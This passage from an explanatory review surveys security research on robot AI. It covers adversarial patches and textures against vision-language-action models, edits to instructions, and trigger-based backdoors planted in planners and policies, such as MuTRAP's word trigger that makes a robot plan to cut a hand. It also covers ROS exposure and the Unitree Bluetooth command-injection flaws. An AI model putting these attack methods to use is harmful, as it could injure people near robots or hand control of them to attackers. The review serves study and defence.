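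In a demonstration by Han and colleagues, a real Franka arm was putting a slice of bread in a basket. It froze when the printed patch came into view, resumed when the researchers removed the patch, and froze again when they put it back. They also report making the arm move forward, a direction they had chosen. That would be redirection, although constant forward movement is a very simple goal. They don't give the number of trials, so we can't tell how reliably either attack works.

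### Attacking a model that starts from noise

Some researchers had found flow-matching models such as π0 harder to disrupt than OpenVLA. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that earlier attacks had simply ignored how these models produce movement. Their patch is 2 to 3 cm wide and sits on the robot's gripper, where it covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image. A white-box attacker computes it once to make the model's estimate v differ as much as possible from the estimate it would give without the patch:

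maximise ‖v(A, o with patch) − v(A, o)‖²

The attacker can compute the patch for any one of the ten updates that turn the noise into movement. Patches computed for one of the first six made the robot fail nearly every simulated task it could otherwise complete, while patches for the last four had almost no effect. In normal use, the patch is in view during all ten updates, so "attacking the first step" refers only to how the attacker computes it.

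An early error has more time to grow. To test this, Tae and Lee showed π0 the patch during one update and a clean image during the others. The error from an early update shrank at first and then grew about threefold, even though the patch was gone. In the simple example with one correct answer, later updates would move the number back towards 0.2. But a real arm can often do a task in several ways, such as going round either side of a cup, and a small early error may lead the model to a different movement. That could explain the growth, though the experiment doesn't test it.

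Patches computed for several early updates worked worse than patches computed for the first update alone. The first-update patches caused 99.8% of tasks to fail, compared with 77.5% for patches covering the first three updates and 79.7% for the first five. Tae and Lee attribute this to different updates requiring conflicting changes to the pixels, which partly cancel out. They did find a conflict between the first update and the last, but they also found that the first update agrees well with its immediate neighbours, which are the ones included in the three-update attack. Their explanation is therefore incomplete. Results for the attacks on several updates also varied a lot between repeated runs, so the attacker's calculation may have become less stable.

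DRIFT shows that an attacker can disrupt a robot, but Tae and Lee say they do not try to steer it towards a chosen behaviour. Their results still undermine the idea that flow matching protects a robot. However, the attacker has to get close enough to put a sticker on the gripper, and someone who can do that could also cover the camera. The sticker's main advantage over covering the camera is that the robot's owner may not notice it.

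### Patches made from a short glimpse, and objects as attacks

Wang and colleagues computed their patches from complete recordings of robots at work, but a visitor to a factory might see only the first few seconds of a task. Xiaofei Wang, Mingliang Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether those few seconds are enough to compute a patch, and they report the results in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*.

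Their method first finds the part of the image where the model's attention is strongest and puts the patch there. It then computes a pattern that moves the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and bends the gripper's path. To bend the path, the program considers 100 possible directions, finds the one that would produce the sharpest turn, and pushes the model's output that way. The attacker chooses this direction to disrupt the movement, not to make the arm do something useful to them.

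The new method's patches caused 81.0% of simulated tasks to fail when made from 30 frames, compared with about 59% for UADA with the same frames. With only 10 frames, the new method's rate fell to 58.7%. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues call the attacker gray-box because it can query the model and use internal signals such as its attention, but cannot change the model or the robot's controller. A visitor who saw the robot for a few seconds would therefore also need that access to its model, for instance through a downloaded copy.

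Another weakness of a flat patch is that its appearance changes as the camera moves. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put their pattern on a ball with a radius of 3 cm. They treated two models, π0 and RDT, as black boxes. To improve the pattern, they made every pixel slightly stronger or weaker at random and ran the robot, then reversed all the changes and ran it again. They then adjusted the pixels in the direction of the more damaging version. Each adjustment takes two runs however many pixels there are, but the whole calculation still took about a week on a powerful graphics processor.

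Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, recolour the object that the robot has to handle. Their difficulty was that the simulator cannot calculate how a change in an object's colours affects the final image. They therefore draw the object in a second program that can, and combine the two pictures:

O = m · F(T) + (1 − m) · B

F(T) is the picture of the object with surface colours T, B is the simulator's picture of everything else, and m is 1 for the pixels where the object is visible and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can then trace an error in the robot's movement back to each colour on the object. The method gives extra weight to moments when the view changes quickly, such as the start of a grasp, because an error at those moments is more likely to ruin the task.

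A targeted version of Tex3D tries to make the robot follow the attacker's chosen path from start to finish. This is more ambitious than a constant push, because the chosen movement changes at every step. However, Tex3D's headline result is a task failure rate of up to 96.7%, which shows disruption but not control, because a robot that drops the cup and a robot that follows the attacker's path both count as failures.

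### What happened on physical robots

Three of these studies measured how often a real arm completed its tasks with and without the attacker's object. All three show disruption.

| Robot and model | Object in view | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Robots arm, OpenVLA | Printed patch | Used only tasks it could normally do | 57% |
| ROKAE arm, OpenVLA, first task | Printed square, 18 cm wide | 72% | 12% |
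| ROKAE arm, OpenVLA, second task | Printed square, 18 cm wide | 58% | 8% |
| Aloha two-armed robot, π0 | Patterned ball | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| Aloha two-armed robot, RDT | Patterned ball | 43.2% | 17.6% |

The ROKAE results come from 50 trials per task and condition, and the drops are far too large to be chance. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues compared the printed square with no square, so they did not measure the effect of an ordinary poster of the same size. In the simulations by Han and colleagues, a harmless picture raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points. A similar effect on the real arm would explain only part of a fall of 50 or 60 points. The square was also large, and the researchers mounted it on a stand facing the camera, so anyone working nearby would have seen it.

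Yang and colleagues do not report a test with a plain ball either. In their simulations, the least effective pattern lowered success by only 8 to 12 points, compared with 31 to 40 for the full attack, so the presence of a ball on the table probably explains no more than 8 to 12 points of the drop. On the real robot, success dropped by 25.6 points for RDT and 31.8 points for π0. They conclude that it dropped by 81.4% and 82.2%, but those figures are the share of the simulated effect that carried over to the real robot.

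The same study suggests that an attacker would want to put the object in view of the wrist cameras. In simulation, a ball visible only to those cameras lowered success by 16 to 21 points, compared with 12 to 15 for one visible only from above. The wrist cameras give the close view that the robot needs for grasping, which may also be why a small sticker on the gripper works so well in DRIFT.

### Redirecting the task through the model's own reasoning

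An attacker who wants a robot to pick up a knife instead of an apple may find it easier to change the model's task than to calculate every movement toward the knife. If the attacker calculated every movement, a printed patch would have to produce the right one from each new camera view, and small errors would accumulate. If the patch instead made the model act as if its task were to pick up the knife, the robot's own skill would correct those errors.

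Some VLA models make this possible because they write out intermediate reasoning before they move. Depending on the model, it may be a subtask in words, the coordinates of a box around the target object, or a planned path. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, describe the process as two predictions:

- reasoning: R ~ P(R | O, I)
- action: a ~ P(a | R, O, I)

O is the robot's observation and I is the user's instruction. A doctored image can change the robot's action either directly or through its reasoning, while the user's instruction stays the same.

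Huang and colleagues first tested how much the reasoning matters by supplying it themselves. They gave each model the instruction for one task, such as picking up a knife, and the reasoning for another, such as picking up an apple. GraspVLA, which normally completed 94.2% of its tasks, followed the reasoning in 94.2% of these trials and the instruction in none. When the researchers hid the instruction, it still completed 92.6% of its tasks. Anyone who controls this model's reasoning therefore has almost complete control over which task it does.

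The reasoning and the instruction had roughly equal influence on the two other models, MolmoAct and InstructVLA. One of these models normally completed about half of its tasks. When its reasoning conflicted with the instruction, it completed the task in the reasoning 12.9% of the time, the task in the instruction 16.3% of the time, and neither in most trials. Even an attacker who could write all of the reasoning would therefore disrupt this model far more often than redirect it.

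TRAP's patch can be a printed tablecloth. The attacker chooses false reasoning R* and a matching action a*, and computes the pattern that minimises

L = L_reasoning + λ₁ L_action + λ₂ L_content + λ₃ L_smooth

The first term, L_reasoning = −Σ log P(r*ₜ | r*₁…r*ₜ₋₁, O, I), falls as each token of the false reasoning becomes more likely, given the ones before it. The second term pushes the action towards the target, which matters for models that only partly follow their reasoning. The last two make the pattern resemble an ordinary picture, such as a sports car, and keep its colours smooth enough to print. The pattern has to work throughout the task because the model keeps writing new reasoning.

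Huang and colleagues report that the attack was effective on all three models, and they also carried it out with paper patches in a physical setup. Handing someone a knife when they asked for an apple is clear redirection, since the attacker picks the object and the robot completes a coherent task with it. But the attacker needs the model or a similar one, and a reliable printed patch may require measurements of the camera's position and of how it reproduces colours. This is also not command, because the attacker can't send a second order without replacing the tablecloth.

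The written reasoning may also reveal the attack, so a person who reads that the robot is reaching for the knife could stop the arm before it gets there.

### Small changes to the instruction

An attacker who cannot put anything in front of the camera may still be able to change the wording of a task, for instance through an app that passes instructions to the robot. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) automates this with only black-box access. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding edits that cause trouble. The model then uses a set of editing tools to change each instruction before the robot receives it.

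The attacker's goals include making the robot use more movements than it needs and making it violate constraints. In both cases, the attacker chooses what kind of problem the robot will have but not its specific actions, so the attack aims at disruption. The trained attacker did as well as or better than GPT-5 mini with the same tools and made fewer edits. All the tests were in simulation.

*SABER* presents its edits as stealthy, but for one of its goals they averaged about 122 characters per task. One of LIBERO's longer instructions, which tells the robot to pick up a black bowl from between a plate and a ramekin and put it on the plate, has only 83 characters. A person who saw the edited instruction would probably notice that something had been added. The attack is more realistic where nobody reads the text, such as between a planner and the policy that carries out its steps.

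Attackers can also redirect a robot with text. According to Xiaofei Wang and colleagues, an earlier attack by Jones, Robey and colleagues adapted methods for jailbreaking chatbots to make a VLA model output chosen actions. The attacker only has to find text that produces the desired movement, and does not have to overcome refusals as when jailbreaking a planner.

### Making a walking robot fall

Many legged robots walk with a different kind of learned policy. It receives joint angles, body tilt and a commanded speed, and outputs new joint positions many times a second. If the policy has no camera input, a printed image cannot affect it. An attacker would have to push the robot or change its commanded speed and direction.

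Engineers usually train these policies with random pushes, so the robot learns to recover from a typical shove. A search can look for untypical ones. In simulation, a program can try many sequences of pushes f₁, f₂, … and keep the one that tilts the robot most, with a limit on how hard each push may be:

maximise tilt(f₁, …, f_T), with every ‖fₜ‖ ≤ F

A sequence of weak pushes can be worse than one strong push. The first might make the robot step sideways, and the second could arrive while that foot is still in the air. Training with random pushes may rarely produce this combination, but a search that uses the robot's response to each push can find it. The same search works on commands, for example by reversing the walking direction at the worst moment in each stride.

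A fall disrupts the robot, and it can still injure someone if the robot is heavy or on a staircase. The two versions require very different access. Someone who pushes a robot has to stand next to it and time each push precisely, which would be hard to do by hand. If an attacker can alter the robot's walking commands, they can already steer it, so the flaw in the policy only adds the ability to make it fall using commands that its software accepts as normal.

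## Can control be planted in a robot's model before it is installed?

An attacker who can alter a robot's model or its training data before installation can teach the model the response they want. The robot then performs the attacker's task with the same learned skill it uses for its owner's. In one simulated test, an arm that saw a particular box abandoned its assigned task and completed the attacker's in 97% of trials. A patch, by contrast, has to work on the model as its developers trained it, and usually makes the robot fail rather than do what the attacker wants.

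### Who supplies a robot's model

A company that wants a robot arm to sort parcels rarely trains a model from scratch. It can download a base model such as OpenVLA, which learned from 970,000 demonstrations, and fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of its own task. It may take some of those examples from a public dataset or pay another firm to do the training. It may also buy an add-on, a small set of trained numbers that adapts a general model to one job. Each of these suppliers can influence what the robot does.

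Poisoning the training data requires no access to the model, but the attacker cannot control how the victim's training uses the added demonstrations. An attacker who alters the model directly or runs its training can check that the backdoor works before passing the model on. Researchers sometimes blur this distinction. *AttackVLA* (2025), which tests several attacks under the same conditions, classifies one called BadVLA as data poisoning, although BadVLA's attacker can also change the training procedure. Gong and colleagues put tampered software packages in a separate category because these compromise the robot's ordinary software, not its model.

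Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, set two conditions for a backdoored model f′:

- P[ f′(x) is wrong ] ≤ σ
- P[ f′(x with trigger) = the attacker's chosen output ] ≥ γ

Here x is an ordinary input, σ is the highest error rate the attacker will tolerate without the trigger, and γ is the lowest success rate they will accept with it. A low σ keeps the buyer from noticing the backdoor. Many published backdoors meet only a weaker version of the second condition, which requires the output with the trigger to be wrong.

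### MuTRAP, a trigger word in a planner

In *MuTRAP* (2025), Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University planted a backdoor in an add-on for a planner. They presented the work at the robotics conference IROS in 2026.

In their set-up, the language model runs on a central server, and the attacker cannot change it. The add-on is a soft prompt, a series of 64 lists of numbers that the system puts in front of each request. These lists act on the model as words would, but training sets their values. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies the data for it, so that it minimises

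L = E[ ℓ( F(P ⊕ x), y ) ] + E[ ℓ( F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ), y* ) ]

- F is the language model, P is the soft prompt, and x is the request, such as "make coffee".
- τ is the trigger word, and ⊕ means joining the pieces end to end.
- y is the correct plan, and y* is the attacker's.
- ℓ measures how far the model's plan is from the plan it should give.

The term with y keeps the model's ordinary plans useful, and the term with y* trains it to follow the attacker's plan when the trigger is present.

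The training set contained 5,000 household tasks from a public collection, each with a list of steps. Al Nahian and colleagues took a tenth of them, about 500, and made a poisoned copy of each one for every trigger word. In these copies, the steps were to find a knife, grab it and cut a hand.

They tested seven open language models with two trigger words each. The attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%, and harmful steps almost never appeared without a trigger. This rate includes partial credit, so a plan that finds and grabs the knife but then cuts an apple would still get two thirds of a point. But even at 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps.

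Earlier attacks on language models used arbitrary triggers such as "cf". MuTRAP instead calculates which two-token words are most likely to produce the malicious plan, and one of the results was "herical". The advantage shows when one add-on contains many triggers:

| | Arbitrary triggers | Calculated triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the weakest of 10 triggers | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| Success of the weakest of 20 triggers | 84.7% | 98.1% |
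| Other words set off the attack, with 10 triggers | 71.6% | 2.5% |
| Other words set off the attack, with 20 triggers | 40.3% | 1.6% |

With ten arbitrary triggers, the model had mostly learned to misbehave whenever an unexpected word followed the request. An owner would soon notice that.

Different trigger words can also set off different acts. In one test, one word produced the plan to cut a hand and another produced a plan to put the cat on the stove and turn the stove on, and each worked 99.1% of the time. An attacker who knew both words could choose between the acts at any time, which comes close to direct control. But they could choose only from acts planted during training, whereas someone who has jailbroken a planner can invent new ones.

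For the physical demonstration, the team used a robot arm on a Segway base, a toy knife and a model hand. They asked the robot to serve an apple and added the trigger. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the hand. The paper gives the trigger as "herical", while Popular Science reports it as "CF". Neither source gives a success rate for the physical robot, so the demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan but not how reliably it does so.

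Al Nahian and colleagues did not try to remove the backdoor. They doubt that an existing method of suppressing suspicious parts of a network would work, because a soft prompt has only a few hundred thousand parameters and losing some could also ruin ordinary plans. A defender could hide words in each request and see how the plan changes, but this would slow down every request. The same group has since built PROTEA, which checks a plan's steps before the robot carries them out. Since the language model is clean, an owner who suspected the soft prompt could also replace it with one trained on data they trust.

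Other researchers have planted backdoors in different parts of the planning stage. According to Al Nahian and colleagues, an earlier attack called BALD fine-tuned the language model, but only for virtual agents. TrojanRobot, which its developers tested on a physical robot, adds a hidden module in front of the part that processes images. *BEAT* plants a backdoor in a vision-language planner so that it follows the attacker's multi-step plan when a trigger object comes into view. Objects are harder to plant as triggers than words because their appearance changes with angle and lighting.

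### BadVLA's two-stage training

A learned policy outputs a long series of movements, and a poorly planted backdoor can ruin the ordinary ones too. In *BadVLA*, Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) trained OpenVLA on images containing a trigger, paired with random movements. The model then failed every task, even without the trigger.

Their solution was to train the response to the trigger separately from ordinary performance. In stage one, they train only the perception part of the model, to minimise

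L = (1/N) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f_ref(xᵢ)‖² − α · (1/N) Σ ‖f(xᵢ with trigger) − f(xᵢ)‖²

Here f(xᵢ) is the list of numbers that the perception part produces for image i, and f_ref(xᵢ) is the list from an untouched copy of the model. The first term, before the minus sign, keeps the encodings of ordinary images as they were. The second term pushes the model to encode an image with the trigger as differently as possible, and α sets that term's weight. The cosine similarity between the two encodings, which can be at most 1, fell from 0.98 to 0.21.

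In stage two, the attacker freezes the perception part and trains the rest of the model on normal demonstrations. The rest learns to act well on ordinary encodings but is never trained on the unusual ones that the trigger produces. As a result, the arm moves off course when the trigger appears.

In simulation, OpenVLA completed between 93% and 100% of its tasks without a trigger and at most 5% with one. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. Both stages were necessary, since a model that skipped stage two could not complete any task.

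Xueyang Zhou and colleagues combine these results into one score:

ASR = min( 1, (1 − S_t/B_t) · (S_n/B_n) )

S and B are the success rates of the backdoored and clean models, with the trigger (t) or without it (n). For example, on one set of tasks with the mug, S_t was 5%, B_t 95%, S_n 100% and B_n 98.3%, which gives a score of 96.4%. The score drops if the backdoored model does its ordinary work badly, because a buyer might notice. It doesn't depend on what the robot did instead of its task, so a high score is evidence only of disruption. The paper describes the attack as targeted in its introduction but as untargeted in its conclusion, which leaves targeted attacks to future work.

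### Poisoned demonstrations that redirect an arm

GoBA, an attack by Zirun Zhou and colleagues, makes a robot do a different task from the one it was instructed to do. The attacker only adds demonstrations to the training data and needs no knowledge of the model. In these demonstrations, the instruction is unchanged, but the scene includes a box with a toxic warning label. The human operator guides the arm to pick up the box and put it on the right side of the work surface.

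Poisoned demonstrations made up 10% of the data. A typical set of tasks in the LIBERO simulator has 500 clean demonstrations, so the attacker would have to add about 56. The table shows what the robots did when the box was present, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| What the robot did | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Touched nothing | 0% | 2.5% |
| Tried to move the box but did not finish | 3.0% | 37.2% |
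| Put the box where the attacker wanted it | 97.0% | 58.4% |

The attacker got the intended result far less often with OpenVLA than with the other model. Counting failures would have made the two look almost equally vulnerable, because OpenVLA failed its real task about 99% of the time under attack. OpenVLA usually tried to move the box, which suggests that it had learned the attacker's goal but could not carry it out. Objects that are hard to grasp also led to more unfinished attempts. Neither model became noticeably worse at its ordinary tasks.

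GoBA succeeded with poisoned data, while BadVLA found that poisoned data only wrecked the model. The results probably differ because BadVLA's comparison used random movements, whereas GoBA used complete demonstrations by a person. A policy can learn a second task from consistent examples, which random movements don't provide.

### Starting positions and slow drift

A trigger in view of the camera can fail if the light is poor or something blocks it. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the position of the arm's joints at the start of a task instead. A later study, *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026), writes this trigger as

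s_trig = s₀ + δ

where s₀ is the normal starting position and δ is a small calculated change. The attacker searches for a δ that is slight enough to look normal but still sets off the backdoor. *State Backdoor* reports over 90% success on five VLA models and five real-world tasks. No suspicious object appears in the room, but someone has to park the arm in the right position or falsify its joint readings.

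*SilentDrift* (2026) makes the robot's response harder to notice. A VLA model that outputs movements in chunks doesn't receive a new image until the robot has finished each chunk. If a chunk has 50 movements and the backdoor adds half a millimetre to each, the gripper is 2.5 cm off target before the model receives another image. SilentDrift activates as the gripper approaches an object, when a small error matters most, and keeps the path smooth, so the robot's miss looks like an ordinary error.

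When the researchers made the model check the scene before every movement, SilentDrift's success rate fell to 56.1%. They conclude that the fundamental weakness is the model's inability to check the scene during a chunk of movements. However, more than half of the attacks still worked without that weakness, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Checking before every movement also slows the robot considerably.

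*TMT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect backdoors in running robots, compares three backdoors on a simulated task where an arm must put two groceries in a basket. With BadVLA, the arm moves away from the groceries, and with GoBA, it picks up the labelled box. With a third backdoor, DropVLA, it approaches normally and then opens its gripper at the wrong moment. The attacker chose that action, but it redirects the robot only in a narrow sense because the arm does no new task. Opening the gripper could still be serious if the arm were holding something hot or heavy.

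| Backdoor | Trigger | What someone must do to set it off | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuTRAP | Rare word | Get the word into a request | Follows a planted plan |
| BEAT | Object | Place it in view | Follows a planted plan |
| GoBA | Labelled box | Place it within reach | Moves the box to a chosen place |
| DropVLA | A combination that includes a red dot | Put the visual part in view | Opens the gripper |
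| State Backdoor | Starting position of the arm | Set the position or falsify its readings | Misbehaves in a way the paper calls targeted |
| BadVLA | Pixel block, mug or stick | Put it in the camera image | Fails |

### Does a backdoor survive the buyer's own training?

A buyer who fine-tunes a tampered model changes its parameters and might erase the backdoor by accident. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, describe INFUSE, an attack meant to prevent this. They fine-tuned clean models on several tasks and measured how much each part changed, partly with

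D = (1/n) Σ |θ_after − θ_before|

where the sum runs over the n parameters θ of one part. The part that outputs movements and the part that reads the arm's position changed 100 to 1,000 times more than the visual and language parts. INFUSE therefore plants the backdoor only in the visual and language parts, which the buyer's training barely touches.

After fine-tuning with clean data, the backdoor in OpenVLA still scored 95.3% in simulation on the measure BadVLA uses. The score was 42.2% when the researchers spread the backdoor over the whole model and 10.8% when they put it only in the parts that change most.

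They also tested INFUSE on a real Franka arm, again after clean fine-tuning. The headline score is 79.8%, but the task success rates give a more modest picture:

| Task | Clean model | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 46% | 44% | 8% |
| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 23% | 6% |
| Put an object in a box | 18% | 18% | 2% |

The arm failed about 70% of its tasks even with a clean model. The trigger clearly lowered average success, from 28.3% to about 5%, but an onlooker would have trouble telling a triggered failure from a normal one. The attack's training pairs the trigger with movements the attacker has chosen, but Jianyi Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the arm made those movements, so their results show only disruption.

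Studies disagree about whether BadVLA survives fine-tuning. Its developers fine-tuned backdoored models on new sets of tasks and report average scores of 91% to 98% afterwards. In the INFUSE tests, BadVLA scored 31.7% on OpenVLA. Jianyi Zhou and colleagues say BadVLA depends on the attacker influencing the buyer's fine-tuning, for instance by keeping some parts of the model frozen. This could explain the gap.

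INFUSE's theory doesn't fully explain why BadVLA's backdoor did not last through fine-tuning. In OpenVLA, BadVLA changes the layer that passes visual information to the language model. INFUSE's measurements put that layer among the stable parts, so the backdoor should have lasted. BadVLA may work only as long as the rest of the model cannot process the unusual encodings properly, and further training may correct this. A buyer's fine-tuning may weaken some backdoors, but INFUSE shows that it is not a dependable way to remove them.

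### Can the buyer find it?

A backdoored model can pass ordinary acceptance tests. Al Nahian and colleagues ran plans for six household tasks in a simulator without any trigger. With Llama-2-7B as the planner, the average success rate was 68.8% with a clean soft prompt and 70.7% with a backdoored one. The differences on individual tasks were much larger. Success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A buyer would have no clean version for comparison, so even a large drop on one task would look like an ordinary weakness.

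A tester might set off the attack without guessing the exact trigger, even though a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token words. MuTRAP's model with ten calculated triggers also responded to other words in up to 2.5% of cases. At the 2.5% rate, if those cases are spread evenly over different words, a tester who added a random word to each of 100 requests would have about a 92% chance of setting off the attack at least once. The tester would have to think of trying this and read the plans. It also wouldn't work for a trigger that is an object or a position of the arm.

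BadVLA and INFUSE both tested two defences, compressing the camera images and adding noise to them. Neither helped much, and INFUSE still scored at least 87.5%. This is unsurprising when the trigger is an object, since a blue mug is still recognisable in a grainy picture. Resetting a fifth of the model's parts lowered INFUSE's score only to 90.4%.

In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a more promising sign of a backdoor in models attacked with BadVLA and INFUSE. When the trigger was in view, its effect came from one small area of the image, and covering that area returned an internal measure of the model's behaviour to its normal range. A monitor could look for such an area while the robot works, without knowing the trigger in advance. This check would probably miss State Backdoor because its trigger is not in the image.

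### How strong does the attacker's position have to be?

One objection is that a backdoor adds little for an attacker who can already alter a robot's model. This is a fair criticism of BadVLA, whose attacker runs the victim's training and has full access to the model. *FlipVLA* (2026) avoids the training stage by flipping selected bits in a finished model, but its attacker needs full knowledge of the model and a way to change the stored copy. The attack only makes the robot fail at its task, which someone with that much access could probably do more simply.

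The objection is weaker against GoBA, since an attacker could upload poisoned demonstrations to a public dataset and wait for someone to use them. Small shared datasets are the more plausible target. One person could produce the 56 demonstrations needed for a small fine-tuning set, but if the attacker needed the same 10% share of OpenVLA's original training data, they would have to add about 108,000.

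An attacker using INFUSE needs control of a base model before its release, but doesn't need control of the buyer's data or the finished robot. The attacker doesn't have to be the original developer, because anyone can publish an altered copy of an open model. One altered copy could end up in many robots.

Once a backdoor is planted, someone still has to trigger it, and the attacker may not know where the robot is. If the trigger is a common object, such as a mug, the owner will eventually set off the backdoor by accident, but the attacker cannot choose when. A rare word or an unusual box lets the attacker choose the time, but the attacker or an accomplice has to present it to the robot.

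## How do these attacks differ from ordinary hacking of robots?

Breaking into a robot's computer is ordinary hacking, and it works even on robots that have no trained models. The attacker can then run their own program without needing a trigger, unlike someone with a backdoor in the robot's model.

### An industrial arm with altered settings

An industrial robot's controller is a computer that turns an order such as "move the first joint 30 degrees to the left" into signals for the motors. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) found software flaws that gave them complete control of such a computer over a network. They demonstrated this on an arm made by ABB. According to Electronic Specifier's *Researchers remotely hack an industrial robot*, the arm had been programmed to draw a straight line.

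One way to spoil the line is to leave the drawing program alone and change the controller's settings. In its simplest form, a controller corrects the arm's position like this:

motor effort = g · (target position − actual position)

The setting g determines how strongly the motor reacts to an error. Suppose holding the arm up against gravity takes 10 units of effort. If g is 20 units per millimetre, the arm settles half a millimetre from its target. If an attacker cuts g to 5, the arm settles 2 millimetres away. Real controllers add terms that reduce this error, so an attacker would have to change those too. Slides from Quarta's 2017 talk *Breaking The Laws Of Robotics* list such settings among the controller's sensitive files, which ABB had only scrambled with a key that anyone could derive from the file itself.

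According to IIoT World's *Industrial Robots Gone Rogue*, the hack introduced manufacturing defects without alerting the operator. Quarta and colleagues warn that small defects in a car or aircraft part could eventually kill someone.

The researchers also searched for exposed industrial robots using search engines for internet-connected devices, and counted 28. The true count may be slightly lower, because their table has five entries for ABB but their text describes three distinct ABB controllers. Electronic Specifier reported more than 80,000 exposed industrial routers "used to control robots", but Quarta's slides say nobody knows which of the routers had a robot behind them.

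### Robots that obey any program on their network

Robots that run ROS, a messaging framework, can be open to strangers even without a programming error. A central program called the master keeps a list of which programs send and receive each kind of data. A new program can use this list to find the source of the camera images, for example, and connect to it. DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues explain in *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (2018) that the master trusts every program that contacts it. The designers of ROS deliberately left out security because they were not security experts and did not clearly understand the threats.

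That is reasonable on a closed laboratory network but dangerous on the public internet. DeMarinis and colleagues scanned the internet three times between December 2017 and January 2018.

| What the machine appeared to be | First scan | Second scan | Third scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with sensors and motors | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Simulator | 37 | 32 | 21 |
| ROS running with nothing connected | 37 | 29 | 26 |
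| Sensors, motors or services only, or unclear | 51 | 48 | 43 |
| Total | 144 | 122 | 102 |

Only about one machine in eight looked like a complete robot. The researchers judged this from the names of the data channels, without connecting to them, so the counts are approximate. Two of the exposed robots turned out to be their own. With the owner's permission, they tested one robot at a US university and could see through its camera and move it.

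Each of these scans took a week because the researchers deliberately sent traffic slowly. *Aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* (2018) reports scanning the whole internet in under five minutes with five rented virtual machines. Both studies are too old to show how many robots are exposed today.

An attacker who reaches an open ROS master has command of the robot, but would need a further flaw for a system takeover.

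### UniPwn and the Wi-Fi password that ran as a command

In September 2025, Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov made public UniPwn, a set of flaws in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids.

The owner of a new Unitree robot uses a phone to send it their Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes how this setup step let attackers in. The robot accepted only encrypted messages, but every affected robot used the same key, which Makris had published. To prove they were authorised, a sender only had to encrypt one fixed word with that key, so anyone who looked it up could pass as the owner.

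The robot's software then inserted the Wi-Fi name and password into a line of commands without checking them, and ran the line with root privileges. If the "password" contained a suitably written command, the computer ran that too, an attack known as command injection.

AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous, connects four entries in the CVE list, the standard catalogue of software flaws. CVE-2025-60250 covers the shared key, CVE-2025-60251 covers the fixed word, and CVE-2025-35027 and CVE-2025-60017 cover two separate places where unchecked Wi-Fi settings ran as commands. According to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*, the shared key and fixed word have severity scores of only 5.0 and 4.7 out of 10. These scores understate how much the two flaws matter because they rate each flaw alone, and a stranger could not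 have reached the command injection without them.

An infected robot has its own Bluetooth radio, and it can use the same key and the same flaw on any similar robot in range. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a database kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, traces all the affected models to the same original software, so one attack could cross from robot dogs to humanoids. How far an infection would travel depends on

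R = m · q

where m is the number of uninfected robots that come within range of an infected one, and q is the chance that the attack works on each. An outbreak grows only while R is above 1. A household with a single robot has an m of zero. In a warehouse with ten robots close together, R would be 4.5 at first even if the attack worked only half the time. AHA! points out that an attacker could also walk an infected robot towards others, which raises m.

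The discoverers' published code only reboots a robot, so it does not demonstrate such an outbreak. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* adds that any real spread would depend on how owners configure and update their robots.

### A second Bluetooth attack, on the Unitree G1

In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed CVE-2026-76640, another way to gain root access to the G1 over Bluetooth. He worked on the robot for about three months. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) summarises the attack.

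The G1 would give any nearby device an encrypted copy of a key that protected its Bluetooth connection. Only Unitree's servers could decrypt the copy, but they did so for anyone with a free account, without checking who owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program accepts more data than it has reserved space for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. Laflamme arranged the excess so that the robot ran his command as root.

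The attacker needed the key from Unitree's servers, although INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) describes the attack as requiring no pairing or credentials, which is true of the Bluetooth connection. Unitree added the missing ownership check in the summer of 2026. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that this blocked the attack on other people's robots, although owners could still obtain the key to their own. Theoutlet found no confirmed firmware release that fixed the flaws inside the robot.

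Laflamme's attack could also spread from robot to robot. He tested this, though only between two robots in one room, whereas the spread of UniPwn's published code was not tested. The ownership check probably also stops the spread, because an infected robot would have to get each new target's key.

### Tampered software packages

An attacker can also alter software before the robot installs it. NVD (2026), the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that Unitree's robots would trust modified firmware updates, because outsiders can obtain the key material that protects the updates. This affected all of Unitree's current robots as of February 2026. But there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so an attacker would probably have to trick the owner into installing it.

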